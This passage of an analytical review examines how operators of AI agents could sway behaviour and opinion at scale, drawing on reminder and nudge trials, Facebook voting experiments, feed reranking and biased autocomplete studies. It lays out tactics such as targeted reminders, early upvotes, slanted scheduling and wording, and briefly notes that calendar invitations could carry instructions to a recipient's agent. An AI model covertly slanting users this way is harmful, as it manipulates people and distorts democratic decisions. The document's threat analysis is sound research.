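A permission could include these limits. Instead of "may send invitations", it could read "may send up to 20 invitations a day, to no more than 50 different people a month". The daily figure is a rate limit and the monthly one is an audience limit. An agent needs both, because almost any rate limit would allow a single post to a mailing list of 400,000 people, and any audience limit would allow 400 emails to the same person.

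*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main gaps, enforcement while an agent runs and limits on aggregation. It treats aggregation mostly as a question of where information comes from and where it can flow. Filling the aggregation gap would help with leaks like the one from the customer database, but it would not necessarily limit how many people an agent may contact.

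Limits on each agent are also not enough when there are many agents. A million assistants with 20 invitations a day each could send 20 million. If one invitation in a hundred brings somebody, it would take 30,000 to fill a hall with 300 seats. Only 3% of the assistants would need to send one invitation each, so no sensible limit per assistant would stop them. The company that runs the assistants could instead allow at most 5,000 invitations to any one event, which would bring about 50 people. But if ten companies each had that limit, they could still send 50,000 between them and fill the hall. A calendar service that all ten used could count the total if it could recognise that the invitations were for the same event.

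Such limits would sometimes block legitimate actions. A school that closes because of snow has to reach every parent within minutes, and a club secretary may have good reason to write to all 400 members. A person could approve these exceptions after seeing a plan that showed the total and the recipients. But none of these proposals tests how often such limits would block legitimate actions, and Noyan's results suggest that a crude rule can block a lot of ordinary work.

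The number of messages is only a rough guide to their influence, so a budget based on measured effects would limit influence more directly. Setting even a simple cap on invitations requires a rough estimate of how many people one more message will prompt to act, and the best evidence on that comes from trials of reminders.

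## Appointments, reminders and government nudge trials

When a doctor's office writes to tell a patient she has a flu-shot appointment next Thursday at 7:30 that she didn't ask for, it does roughly what an AI agent does when it adds an event to someone's calendar. She can cancel the appointment or not go. The psychologist Gretchen Chapman and her colleagues tested such appointments in two trials, the closest there are to a test of calendar invitations.

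### Appointments nobody asked for

The earlier trial, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2010, enrolled faculty and staff at Rutgers University. According to a summary by Nudge Lebanon, a behavioural science organisation, one group received an email with the day, time and place of a flu shot appointment. The other received an email about free flu shots with a booking link. Chapman, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Default clinic appointments promote influenza vaccination uptake without a displacement effect* that 45% of the 239 people with appointments got a shot, against 33% of the 239 who had to book. But the researchers in the 2010 trial counted shots at only one campus clinic, so they could not rule out that the appointments drew people who would otherwise have got their shots at pharmacies or other sites.

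The 2016 paper reports a new trial that looked for this displacement among 886 patients of a medical practice in suburban New Jersey. In September, a third of them got a letter giving them an early-morning appointment at the practice's flu clinic, a third got a letter inviting them to book one, and a third got no letter. By the following March, the practice had vaccinated 27% of the patients given appointments, 18% of those invited to book and 17% of those sent no letter. The invitation to book made almost no difference (52 vaccinated patients instead of 51), though a trial of this size could easily miss an effect of one or two percentage points.

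Some of the gain from the appointments may still have been displacement. Compared with the patients who got no letter, those with appointments had 40 more shots at the flu clinic but 11 fewer at ordinary office visits. The fall was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but displacement can't be ruled out. To count shots given outside the practice as well, Chapman and colleagues asked all the patients where they had got theirs, and about a third replied. Of these, 74% of the appointment group reported a shot somewhere, compared with 65% of those invited to book and 66% of those without a letter. The difference became significant only when the researchers adjusted for age and for vaccination the year before. A rough calculation from the raw counts puts the true effect of an appointment, compared with an invitation to book, between a fall of 3 percentage points and a rise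 of 22. The appointments probably did raise the total, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim than the 300 questionnaires can support.

Most of the 295 patients who were given an appointment did not use it. 131 cancelled, and 117 of the other 164 never came. The practice held about four empty slots for each additional patient it vaccinated. If the imagined assistant booked clinic appointments for people who hadn't asked, it could fill the schedule with appointments that many of them wouldn't keep, leaving no slots for people who wanted one.

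*Supplement to “RCTs to Scale”* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) defines a default as whatever happens if a person stays passive. Automatic pension saving is a default because people who ignore the letter about it end up saving. The flu appointments don't meet this definition, since people who ignore them don't get a shot, and neither do ordinary calendar entries. But an agent with access to a user's email could set a default by announcing that it will send a comment to the city council on Friday unless the user objects. DellaVigna and Linos note that defaults tend to have larger effects, so the flu trials probably underestimate what an agent could do this way. A calendar invitation can also carry instructions to the recipient's own AI agent, which might act on them before the recipient has decided anything.

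### Do reminders create visits or move them?

In a far larger test of reminders, Milkman and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to receive one of 22 text messages about flu shots or no message. Over three months, the texts raised the pharmacy vaccination rate by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from roughly 29%. In a later trial by the same group, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (2024), reminders raised the share of people who got a COVID-19 booster within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points, from about 5%. They also raised flu vaccinations by 0.34 points, so counting only boosters would miss part of the effect. Offering a free ride to the vaccination site added nothing, although both experts and laypeople had expected it to help.

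*Text messaging reminders for influenza vaccine in primary care* gives a similar estimate, a rise of 2.6 points, from 155 British doctors' practices with about 102,000 patients. But the plausible range ran from −0.1 to 5.3 points, which is very wide for so many people. The researchers assigned whole practices to send texts or not, and patients of one practice share a doctor and often a neighbourhood. The same problem would arise if an AI assistant reminded everyone in one city and nobody in another, because there would be only two cases to compare, however many people lived in them.

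At face value, the three trials imply one extra vaccination for every 38 to 95 people texted. But neither pharmacy records nor a 30-day count can rule out the kind of displacement that Saccardo and colleagues found at UCLA Health.

In their analysis, reminders had less effect on people without a recent flu shot and people in Republican-leaning counties, two groups with less interest in COVID-19 vaccination on average. Across 123 nudge trials, effects also tended to be smaller where few people in the comparison group acted. Saccardo and colleagues first attributed this to "baseline motivation", but changed the term to "baseline propensity" in a July 2025 revision. The new term is safer because distance or working hours, as well as reluctance, may keep people away.

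Reminders mostly help people do what they were already inclined to do, but they can still cause political harm. If agents sent reminders about a public hearing to only one side of a dispute, they could change who attended without changing anyone's mind.

### Does a tenth reminder still work?

In the Walmart trial, the most effective messages reached people on more than one day. The best was a pair of texts, sent three days apart, telling patients that a flu shot was "waiting for you". This suggests that a second reminder can help, but the messages also differed in wording, and a result for two texts may not apply to ten.

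*Effect of Text Messaging and Behavioral Interventions on COVID-19 Vaccination Uptake* (2022) describes a less successful attempt in Philadelphia. Only 3.2% of 16,045 patients responded within a month. Texts did no better than phone calls, and messages that drew on behavioural science did no better than standard ones. The researchers suggest this was partly because the health system had already written to patients by email and through its online portal, so the trial included many people who had ignored an earlier message.

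Repeated reminders can draw fewer responses each time even if nobody has grown tired of them. Suppose 100 people in a town would get a shot if they remembered, and each reminder works on half of those who are left. The first brings in 50 people, the second 25 and the third 12 or 13.

New wording may help when people are tired of an agent's reminders, but it would not help much once the agent had reached everyone inclined to go. Either could explain the falling click rates on repeated notifications. The vaccination trials compared different messages, not long series of them, so they provide little evidence of how quickly reminders become less effective, and multiplying the effect of one reminder by ten would be a guess.

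### 126 trials from two government units

Vaccination may be unusual, because many people intend to get a shot but forget. Broader evidence comes from nudge units, government teams that apply behavioural science to public services. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of every trial that two American units ran between 2015 and July 2019. The units were the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities.

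The two economists kept the randomised trials with a clear comparison group and a yes-or-no outcome, and left out those that used financial incentives or true defaults. That gave them 126 trials with about 240 nudges and 23 million people. In one, a letter encouraged members of the armed forces to rejoin a savings plan. In another, a city sent postcards asking people to bring their homes up to local rules.

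In 26 academic papers that tested 74 nudges on about 505,000 people, the average effect was 8.7 percentage points, from a starting rate of 26%. In the government trials, it was 1.4 points, from about 17%. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people who know the research to forecast the effect in the government trials, the median guess was 4 points, though practitioners who ran nudges themselves guessed 1.95.

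In the published version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. Researchers often don't write up trials that find nothing, and journals often don't print them, which inflates the average published effect. The typical group in the academic trials had 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points would usually miss statistical significance in a trial that size and go unpublished. If it did reach significance, that would mostly be because chance had exaggerated its effect. The typical government group had about 10,000 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.8 points, and the units reported every result.

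Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. About 28% of the academic nudges involved in-person contact, compared with fewer than 1% of the government ones, which mostly arrived by email, letter or postcard. AI agents also mostly send messages, so the government figure is the better starting point for them. Saccardo and colleagues add that academics tended to measure outcomes more narrowly and to study people who were more ready to act, which would also raise the academic figures.

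The 1.4-point average mixes the effect of sending a message with the effect of sending a better one, because the comparison group also received some communication in 39% of the government nudges. The average may also overstate the effect of a typical nudge. In the 16 trials that researchers later wrote up as papers, the average effect was 0.97 points, but half of the nudges had an effect of 0.5 points or less.

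It also matters whether one applies the result as an increase of 1.4 percentage points or as a relative increase of 8%. The two are equivalent at a starting rate of 17%, but not at lower rates. Suppose a council hearing normally draws 1% of a plan's 10,000 supporters and 1% of its 10,000 opponents, and AI agents remind only the supporters. If the reminders add 1.4 points, 240 supporters and 100 opponents will attend. If they raise supporters' attendance by 8%, only 108 supporters will attend. Nudges tend to have less effect where few people act anyway, so the real figure is probably closer to 108.

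### The dispute over the average

*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so researchers can compare outcomes as different as calories and savings. If 17% of people would act without a nudge, an effect of this size would raise that to about 31%, by a standard conversion.

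An earlier version of the paper gave 0.45. *Nick Brown writes* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objected that that figure was implausibly large and that the data included 11 articles by Brian Wansink, a food researcher with multiple retractions.

Two groups of critics then corrected the average for publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined many models of how such bias might work, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best. They estimated d = 0.04. Szászi and colleagues used a different correction and got −0.01. Mertens and colleagues had already calculated that the effect could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe, but they thought the evidence for severe bias was only partial.

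The phrase "no evidence" is also too strong for Maier and colleagues' results. In their main analysis, the data fitted a small average effect about as well as no average effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.11, and the data favoured an average effect by about 3 to 1. They did find evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information and for those that assist people, for example with reminders. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the evidence was inconclusive.

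The corrected figure, d = 0.04, is close to the government trials' result when both are expressed in the same units. From a starting rate of 17%, it is a rise of about one percentage point, while the nudge units' rise of 1.4 points is roughly d = 0.05. For an operator with a million users, the important question is whether the average effect is 0.04 or zero, and small trials can't answer it.

Later reviews disagree about this. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes an analysis that pooled 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. It found a small positive effect that became indistinguishable from zero after correction, although most of the 14 were of low or critically low quality. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction but stayed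 clearly above zero. However, its data include financial incentives and skills training, so nudges alone may have a smaller effect.

An AI agent could try to influence people by hinting at what their neighbours think. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covered 89 studies of health messages about what other people do or approve of, and found a small average effect that disappeared after correction.

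The most sceptical recent result comes from *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of climate-friendly behaviour. The average effect was 0.093 in the desired direction before correction and zero after it, and the data favoured zero by more than 60 to 1. But only 11 of the estimates came from interventions that the original reviewers classed as nudges. For these, the corrected effect was 0.17 and the evidence was inconclusive.

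The overall result also depends on how one explains the larger effects in small studies. Nearly all the weight in the analysis went to a model that treats this pattern as a distortion. Without models of that type, the evidence no longer favoured either side. Part of the pattern may reflect a real difference in methods, since a research team can visit 50 households in person but not 50,000, and visits may work better than letters. The correction would then remove that real difference along with the bias. This would hardly change the outlook for an operator of AI agents who relies on messages, because the wrongly removed effects would come from visits.

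### How a zero average can include nudges that work

Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to the averages, whether or not they are corrected. They looked up the largest and smallest effects among the food studies that Mertens and colleagues had included in their meta-analysis. The largest, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when portions were 50% bigger. The smallest, d = −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. Fewer people chose those dishes, as the researchers had expected, but Mertens and colleagues counted this as a nudge that backfired. The average of the two effects is 1.42, which doesn't describe the result of either study.

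Among the reminders, the largest effect came from texts telling teenagers when to go to bed. The texts had no significant effect across all 46 participants, but the meta-analysis used only the result for the 20 who were white. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) make the same general objection to the academic average of 8.7 points in a companion post, *Meaningless Means #2*.

Even among similar nudges, some can work when the average effect is zero. Suppose eight of ten messages do nothing, one raises attendance by 5 points and one lowers it by 5. The average effect is zero, but an organiser who knew which message raised attendance would use that one. Maier and colleagues found that effects varied in nearly every area they examined, and they acknowledge that some nudges may work even where the average is zero.

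Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) extends the argument by questioning the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, 91% of the estimates are positive, so a bell curve centred near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the same data would appear if most nudges did almost nothing, a few had large effects and hardly any backfired. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. The post therefore averages only the positive effects implied by Maier and colleagues' model and gets d = 0.26.

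That number is less impressive than it seems, because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average, even when the whole curve centres on zero. Someone who has to choose one nudge in advance can't count on getting a good one, but trying many and dropping the failures makes success much more likely.

### What an agent could gain by testing

A company that runs AI agents for a million users is in a good position to test which reminders work. An AI model can write twenty versions of a reminder in seconds, and the company can assign them to users at random and count how many act on each. Testing should also be more reliable than expert judgement, because neither experts nor laypeople predicted which message would do best in the Walmart trial.

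The company's gain depends on the size of the test. Suppose twenty versions add an average of 1.4 percentage points to a starting rate of 17%, with a standard deviation of half a point in their true effects. If 50,000 people receive each version, the version that scores best will typically appear to add about 2.4 points and actually add about 2.3. Sent to another million people, it would change about 23,000 decisions, compared with 14,000 for an average version.

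With 500 people per version, the size of a typical academic trial, the winner would appear to add nearly 5 points but would add only about 1.7. Most of the apparent gain would be luck, because picking the largest of many noisy results exaggerates the effect, as publication bias does. A large operator has more people to influence and can therefore also learn more reliably what influences them.

The assumed half-point spread may be too large, because the Philadelphia trial found no detectable difference between behavioural and standard wording. If all twenty versions work equally well, testing them will not improve the results.

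One way an agent could personalise reminders is by choosing whom to contact, for example people who had a flu shot last year. This gains little if messages are free, because messaging everyone reaches the same people, but it matters more when the number of messages is limited. Suppose a reminder raises uptake by 5 percentage points among a fifth of the population and by half a point among everyone else, which again averages 1.4 points. Sending 100,000 messages at random would change 1,400 decisions, while sending them only to the responsive fifth would change 5,000. A cap on messages would therefore restrain an operator that knows who is responsive much less than one that sends messages at random.

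An agent might also choose a different message for each person, which helps only if people respond to different messages. If half respond only to a message about convenience and half only to one about protecting their family, and the matching message adds 2.8 points in each half, then sending everyone the same message adds 1.4 points overall, while perfect matching adds 2.8. Real matching would be far from perfect. The analysis that Stehlík describes found no reliable sign of when nudges work, even though the underlying studies had about 30 million participants. An assistant's records of its own users might be more informative, but the trials described here don't show whether they are.

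Such gains (9 points for an appointment, 2 for a text, another point for better wording) can't simply be added together, because the effects overlap. In Chapman and colleagues' trial, the practice phoned patients the day before any appointment they had. The group with automatic appointments therefore got far more calls than the group that had to book, so the 9 points already include the effect of a reminder. Two messages may also prompt the same forgetful people, so that sending both achieves little more than sending one. Ten reminders that each add 1.4 points when tested alone could together add 14 points, or 1.4, or less if people start ignoring them all. The total could also exceed the sum if one action makes another more useful, as when an appointment gives people something to be reminded of.

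Displacement makes adding up trial results even less reliable. Suppose one clinic's reminders draw 100 patients from a rival, and the rival's reminders draw 100 patients back. Each clinic can run a sound trial and report 100 extra visits, although the total number of visits has not changed. A trial comparing the whole set of messages with no messages would avoid the need to add up separate results, but it would also be inaccurate if messages spread between friends, because some of their effect would fall on people who were not sent them.

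## Voting messages, feed order and writing suggestions

Facebook has run trials large enough to measure both how a message affects the people who see it and how it spreads between friends. The first included every adult American who opened the site on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections.

### A voting message for 60 million people

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), about 60 million users saw a message at the top of the page encouraging them to vote. It had a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,044 users, chosen at random, saw the same message without the pictures of friends, and 613,096 saw no message.

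People can click "I Voted" without voting, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures of friends than among those who saw no message. The trial found no average effect from the message without pictures, so the pictures seem to explain most of the increase. But the margin of error on that second comparison is about half a percentage point either way, so the plain message may have had a small effect that the trial missed.

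The main result is also imprecise, despite the 61 million participants. Facebook withheld the message from only 1% of users, and only about one user in ten had a matching voting record, which left roughly 63,000 people in the comparison group. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. A larger comparison group would have narrowed that range.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message directly produced about 60,000 votes, assuming it had no effect on users they could not match. If it had worked equally well on all 60 million people, it would have produced about 234,000 votes, though some of those people were not registered to vote.

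The message may have added far more votes through friends. People who saw no message still had friends who did, so comparing the two groups directly misses any effect that spread between them. The researchers also compared people whose friends had seen the message with people whose friends had not. Each close friend who saw it raised a person's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points. They defined close friends as those who interacted most on Facebook, about ten per user, and found no sign that other friends affected turnout. They estimated that close friends accounted for another 280,000 votes.

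That estimate is less certain than the direct one. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoff between close and ordinary friends was arbitrary. When they randomly shuffled the message assignments, chance alone often produced effects of up to about 0.17 points, not far below the 0.22 they observed.

Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to see the messages and 73.91% among those assigned to see none, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44. They estimate that the messages produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. The second trial supports the first but is not independent of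 it, because several researchers worked on both and Facebook employees took part each time.

Displacement matters less here than in the vaccination trials, because nobody can cast a missed vote a month later. Cancellation matters more, because Facebook showed the message to supporters of both parties, so the extra votes probably changed the margin between the parties much less than the total. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000. If such a message made each person who saw it 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote, making up that difference would have required showing it to about 138,000 of Al Gore's supporters and none of Bush's. If the effect were at the low end of the plausible range, it would have taken about 900,000.

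Reminders might do more in elections that few people know about. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), participants used a simulated version of Facebook. Among 267 people who saw voting reminders, the number who had heard of an upcoming special election rose from 55 to 131. In a comparison group of the same size, it rose from 44 to 50. But the study measured only awareness and stated intentions, and many people who intend to vote do not.

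An AI assistant could easily send a message like Facebook's, and with access to its users' calendars and contacts, it could also tell them which friends were going to vote or attend a meeting. It is not known whether people would react to an assistant's report as they did to their friends' faces. If they did, much of the effect would occur among people who had never used the assistant, and its records would not include it.

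### One early vote on a comment

The pictures in the Facebook message showed people what others had done. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested a much weaker signal of the same kind, a single vote. Their five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. They gave some new comments an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote, and left the rest alone.

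According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, an artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment too. This increase is relative, so if 5% of readers would normally upvote a comment, 6.6% would after the artificial upvote. That is 1.6 extra votes per 100 readers, if the effect lasted that long. But later readers see each extra vote, which can attract more. Comments given an artificial upvote ended up with ratings 25% higher on average.

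Downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but they also attracted upvotes from readers who apparently thought the comment deserved better. These two reactions cancelled out in the long-run ratings, according to Taylor (2013) in the *Science* paper on Social Influence Bias.

A simple formula describes the difference. If each extra vote brings in r more votes of the same kind, after subtracting votes against it, one vote eventually becomes

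1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is between −1 and 1. With r at 0.5, one vote becomes two, and with r at 0.9 it becomes ten. If readers push back more than they imitate, r is negative and the total ends up smaller than the vote that started it. At 1 or above, the votes would keep multiplying until the site ran out of readers. An early action therefore snowballs when people can see it, take it as a guide and have no strong urge to correct it.

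Taylor reports little evidence that an upvote raised ratings by attracting different readers, such as people who mostly give upvotes. Instead, the same kinds of users gave a larger share of upvotes, which suggests that the artificial vote changed some people's judgement of the comment.

The result may not hold everywhere. Upvotes snowballed on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, fun or general news. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, suggested in MIT News that this site's users might simply have been inclined to be positive. In a more hostile forum, downvotes might snowball instead.

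AI agents could exploit this effect because they can respond within seconds of a post appearing. If a million assistants upvoted whatever their users' friends wrote, each vote would be an ordinary favour, and many would arrive before any human had read the post. But if nearly every post got an early upvote, the votes would no longer help readers tell posts apart, and readers might learn to ignore them. An operator would gain an advantage if its agents favoured one side while other people's agents did nothing.

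### Moving posts up and down a feed

A site can also influence people by choosing what they see first. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that changed their feed before they saw it. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension acted on posts that expressed at least four of them.

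The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension did not change the feeds for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved the hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds, at random positions in some participants' feeds. Each experiment had a comparison group whose feeds were unchanged.

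The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts to about three years of change in American attitudes. That comparison makes the effect sound more durable than the evidence allows, because they did not test whether it lasted beyond that day. The plausible ranges also come close to zero, at 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second.

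About 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience on X, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed to Northeastern Global News that the team had not removed anything. But moving hostile posts down the feed cut participants' exposure to them by 91%, which is close to removal for anyone who doesn't scroll far.

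The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slight changes in ranking. The effect may not shrink in proportion to the change in exposure, since the added posts raised exposure by only 23% but moved feelings about as far as the 91% cut did. Perhaps adding hostile posts affects feelings more than removing them, or the two estimates may be too rough to compare.

Studies of the feeds companies actually use have had mixed results. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared posts chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm with the newest posts from the accounts people followed. The algorithm's choices made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) found little effect on polarization in three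 experiments with YouTube recommendations about gun policy and the minimum wage. Researchers who switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election detected no change in political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that last result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, those who were switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalty and their feelings about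 the other party did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following. Among users who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who weren't switched. Posts from these accounts would still appear after users returned to the chronological feed. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because only 24% of participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, and people who choose it may be more easily influenced by the algorithm.

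An AI agent's actions can have similar lasting effects. If it signs a user up for a newsletter or adds a weekly meeting to their calendar, both will continue after the company corrects the slant that led to them. A trial that compared users before and after the correction might show no difference, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the slant had no effect.

### Suggestions that finish a sentence

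Writing assistants can influence people while helping them express their own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. A separate group of 500 judges found that the assistant had affected the opinions in the posts. The writers' answers to a survey afterwards had also moved towards the assistant's side, which suggests that they had done more than accept convenient wording.

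AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the bias, and that the researchers got a similar result with a second topic. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that people writing with the assistant do not feel they are being persuaded, because they believe they are expressing their own thoughts.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran a later, larger study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, which Science Advances published in March 2026. Its two experiments involved a total of 2,582 people and covered topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were again unaware of the bias.

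The researchers also gave people prewritten arguments of the same kind to read. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that these had a weaker effect than the writing suggestions, which suggests that the arguments alone did not account for the suggestions' effect. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept a suggestion partly write the biased view themselves, and writing something can make a person more inclined to believe it.

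Warnings did not prevent the shift, whether participants read them before or after writing. A company's notice that its assistant might be biased might therefore do little to protect even the users who read it. A more specific warning that identified the slanted sentence might work better, but someone would first have to find the slant.

The researchers used strong, deliberate biases, chose the topics, and surveyed participants soon after they wrote. The next day, a participant had no reason to defend an opinion from an online exercise. Someone writing to a council about their own street may have firmer views and reject suggestions that don't fit them, or may be in a hurry and accept whatever looks reasonable.

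The text can also affect readers when the writer's opinion does not change. An assistant could make 10,000 residents' letters to a council slightly more favourable to a development without changing what any resident believes. This effect on readers may matter more for AI agents than for the autocomplete tools in the experiments. An agent that writes the whole letter has more control over what the council reads, although the effect on the user's own opinion could be weaker because the user composes less.

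### What a slight slant could change

Naaman worries about many people using the same biased model. He told Science News that to change the outcome of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The slant needed to sway that many people depends mostly on how many are close to changing their minds.

Suppose a million people each have a position from 0 to 100 on a local measure, and vote for it if they are above 50. An assistant's wording moves everyone up by one point. If people are spread evenly, about 10,000 of them switch to voting for the measure. If opinion is so divided that only one person in a thousand is less than a point below 50, about 1,000 do. The average shift is the same in both cases, and nearly everyone votes as they would have anyway.

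No experiment described here tested a shift that small, and several things could shrink it. Few people ask an assistant for help with politics on any given day, and rival assistants may lean the other way. Users with strong views may notice wording that doesn't sound like them. But a single model can serve a large share of the population, and its copies would all lean in the same direction.

An assistant has more frequent opportunities to influence people through ranking than through wording. Each time it summarises an inbox of forty emails, it selects which to mention first, much as a feed puts one post on top. Someone who reads only the summary may never learn about any emails it leaves out. The feed experiments suggest that such choices can affect opinions, but people know their own inboxes better than a feed of strangers' posts, and they may look for a message they expect.

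Slanted scheduling is the least studied of the three. An assistant might treat work calls as fixed and community meetings as movable whenever the two clash. Each user would occasionally miss a meeting for a sensible reason, but attendance would fall across the city. The trials of default appointments show that a date in the calendar can affect what people do, but they tested medical appointments, not the effect of always moving one kind of event.

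### The same person, many times

Unlike the Facebook message, which influenced many people once, an assistant that people use every day can influence each of them many times. Its total effect then depends on how much of each change lasts.

If an assistant moves a user's opinion by 0.1 points a day on a 100-point scale, and a share s of the accumulated shift survives to the next day, the total approaches

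0.1/(1 − s)

If half of the shift survives each day, the total never exceeds 0.2 points, but if 99% survives, the total reaches about 6.3 points after 100 days and eventually approaches 10. The daily push is the same in both cases, so measuring it alone cannot show which case applies. The formula also assumes that the push stays constant, but real users may stop paying attention, or resist once they notice a pattern.

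Most of the experiments measured only the effect of a brief or single intervention. The writing studies tested people soon after they had written, and the feed re-ranking study tested them after a week. The artificial-vote experiment lasted five months, but each comment received only one artificial vote. Gauthier and colleagues' study came closest to testing long exposure, at seven weeks. However, it asked about policies and current events only at the end, so its results can't show whether opinions moved a little every week or all at once in the first few days.

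Laboratory studies suggest that some of an AI's influence can persist, at least briefly, in people's later judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. After each answer, they saw a biased AI's verdict and could change their own. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased than before. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) used an invented medical task and found that people kept making a biased system's mistakes after it stopped helping them. But people have no firm prior opinions about unfamiliar medical images, and political views may be much harder to change.

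There is little evidence from real assistants over longer periods. In the month-long study of conversations about misinformation, people agreed with the chatbot more as the weeks passed, but this does not show that the chatbot caused the change or that a slanted chatbot would have the same effect.

Anderson and colleagues argue that the usual way of building assistants makes gradual harm hard to notice. Companies train their models partly on people's choices between two replies, which show their immediate preferences. Regret or dependence may appear weeks later, when nobody can trace it to a particular reply, and companies rarely learn what a user did after a conversation. Training and single-session tests therefore provide very little data about what happens to people later.

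Anderson and colleagues' evidence of actual harm comes partly from news reports in which families describe weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, sometimes followed by a stay in hospital. These reports make gradual harm believable, but they can't show how common it is or how much of it the chatbot caused. Anderson and colleagues are concerned mainly with personal advice, not political influence. They want companies to follow users over time and judge the whole course of use instead of single replies, which would suit both.

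Longer tests need far fewer people, provided the shifts last. If opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a single-session test would need about 630,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points. If that shift were repeated daily for 100 days and 99% of the accumulated shift survived each day, about 160 people per group would be enough. Some would drop out, as nearly 18% of participants did during the seven-week study on X, and the comparison group would need an assistant without the slant for the whole period. If half of the accumulated shift faded every day, the longer test would almost certainly miss it, but the total would be only 0.2 points.

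## Fake account networks, from Russia's 2016 campaign to AI agents in 2026

A slanted assistant can influence only the people who use it. To reach other people, an operator can open social media accounts for invented people. The accounts need no special access, because anyone may register, follow, post and reply. Platforms generally ban networks of these accounts, but a moderator who looks at one account may see what looks like an ordinary person with opinions. No single post reveals the violation, which is that one operator directs all the accounts.

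### Running a thousand people who don't exist

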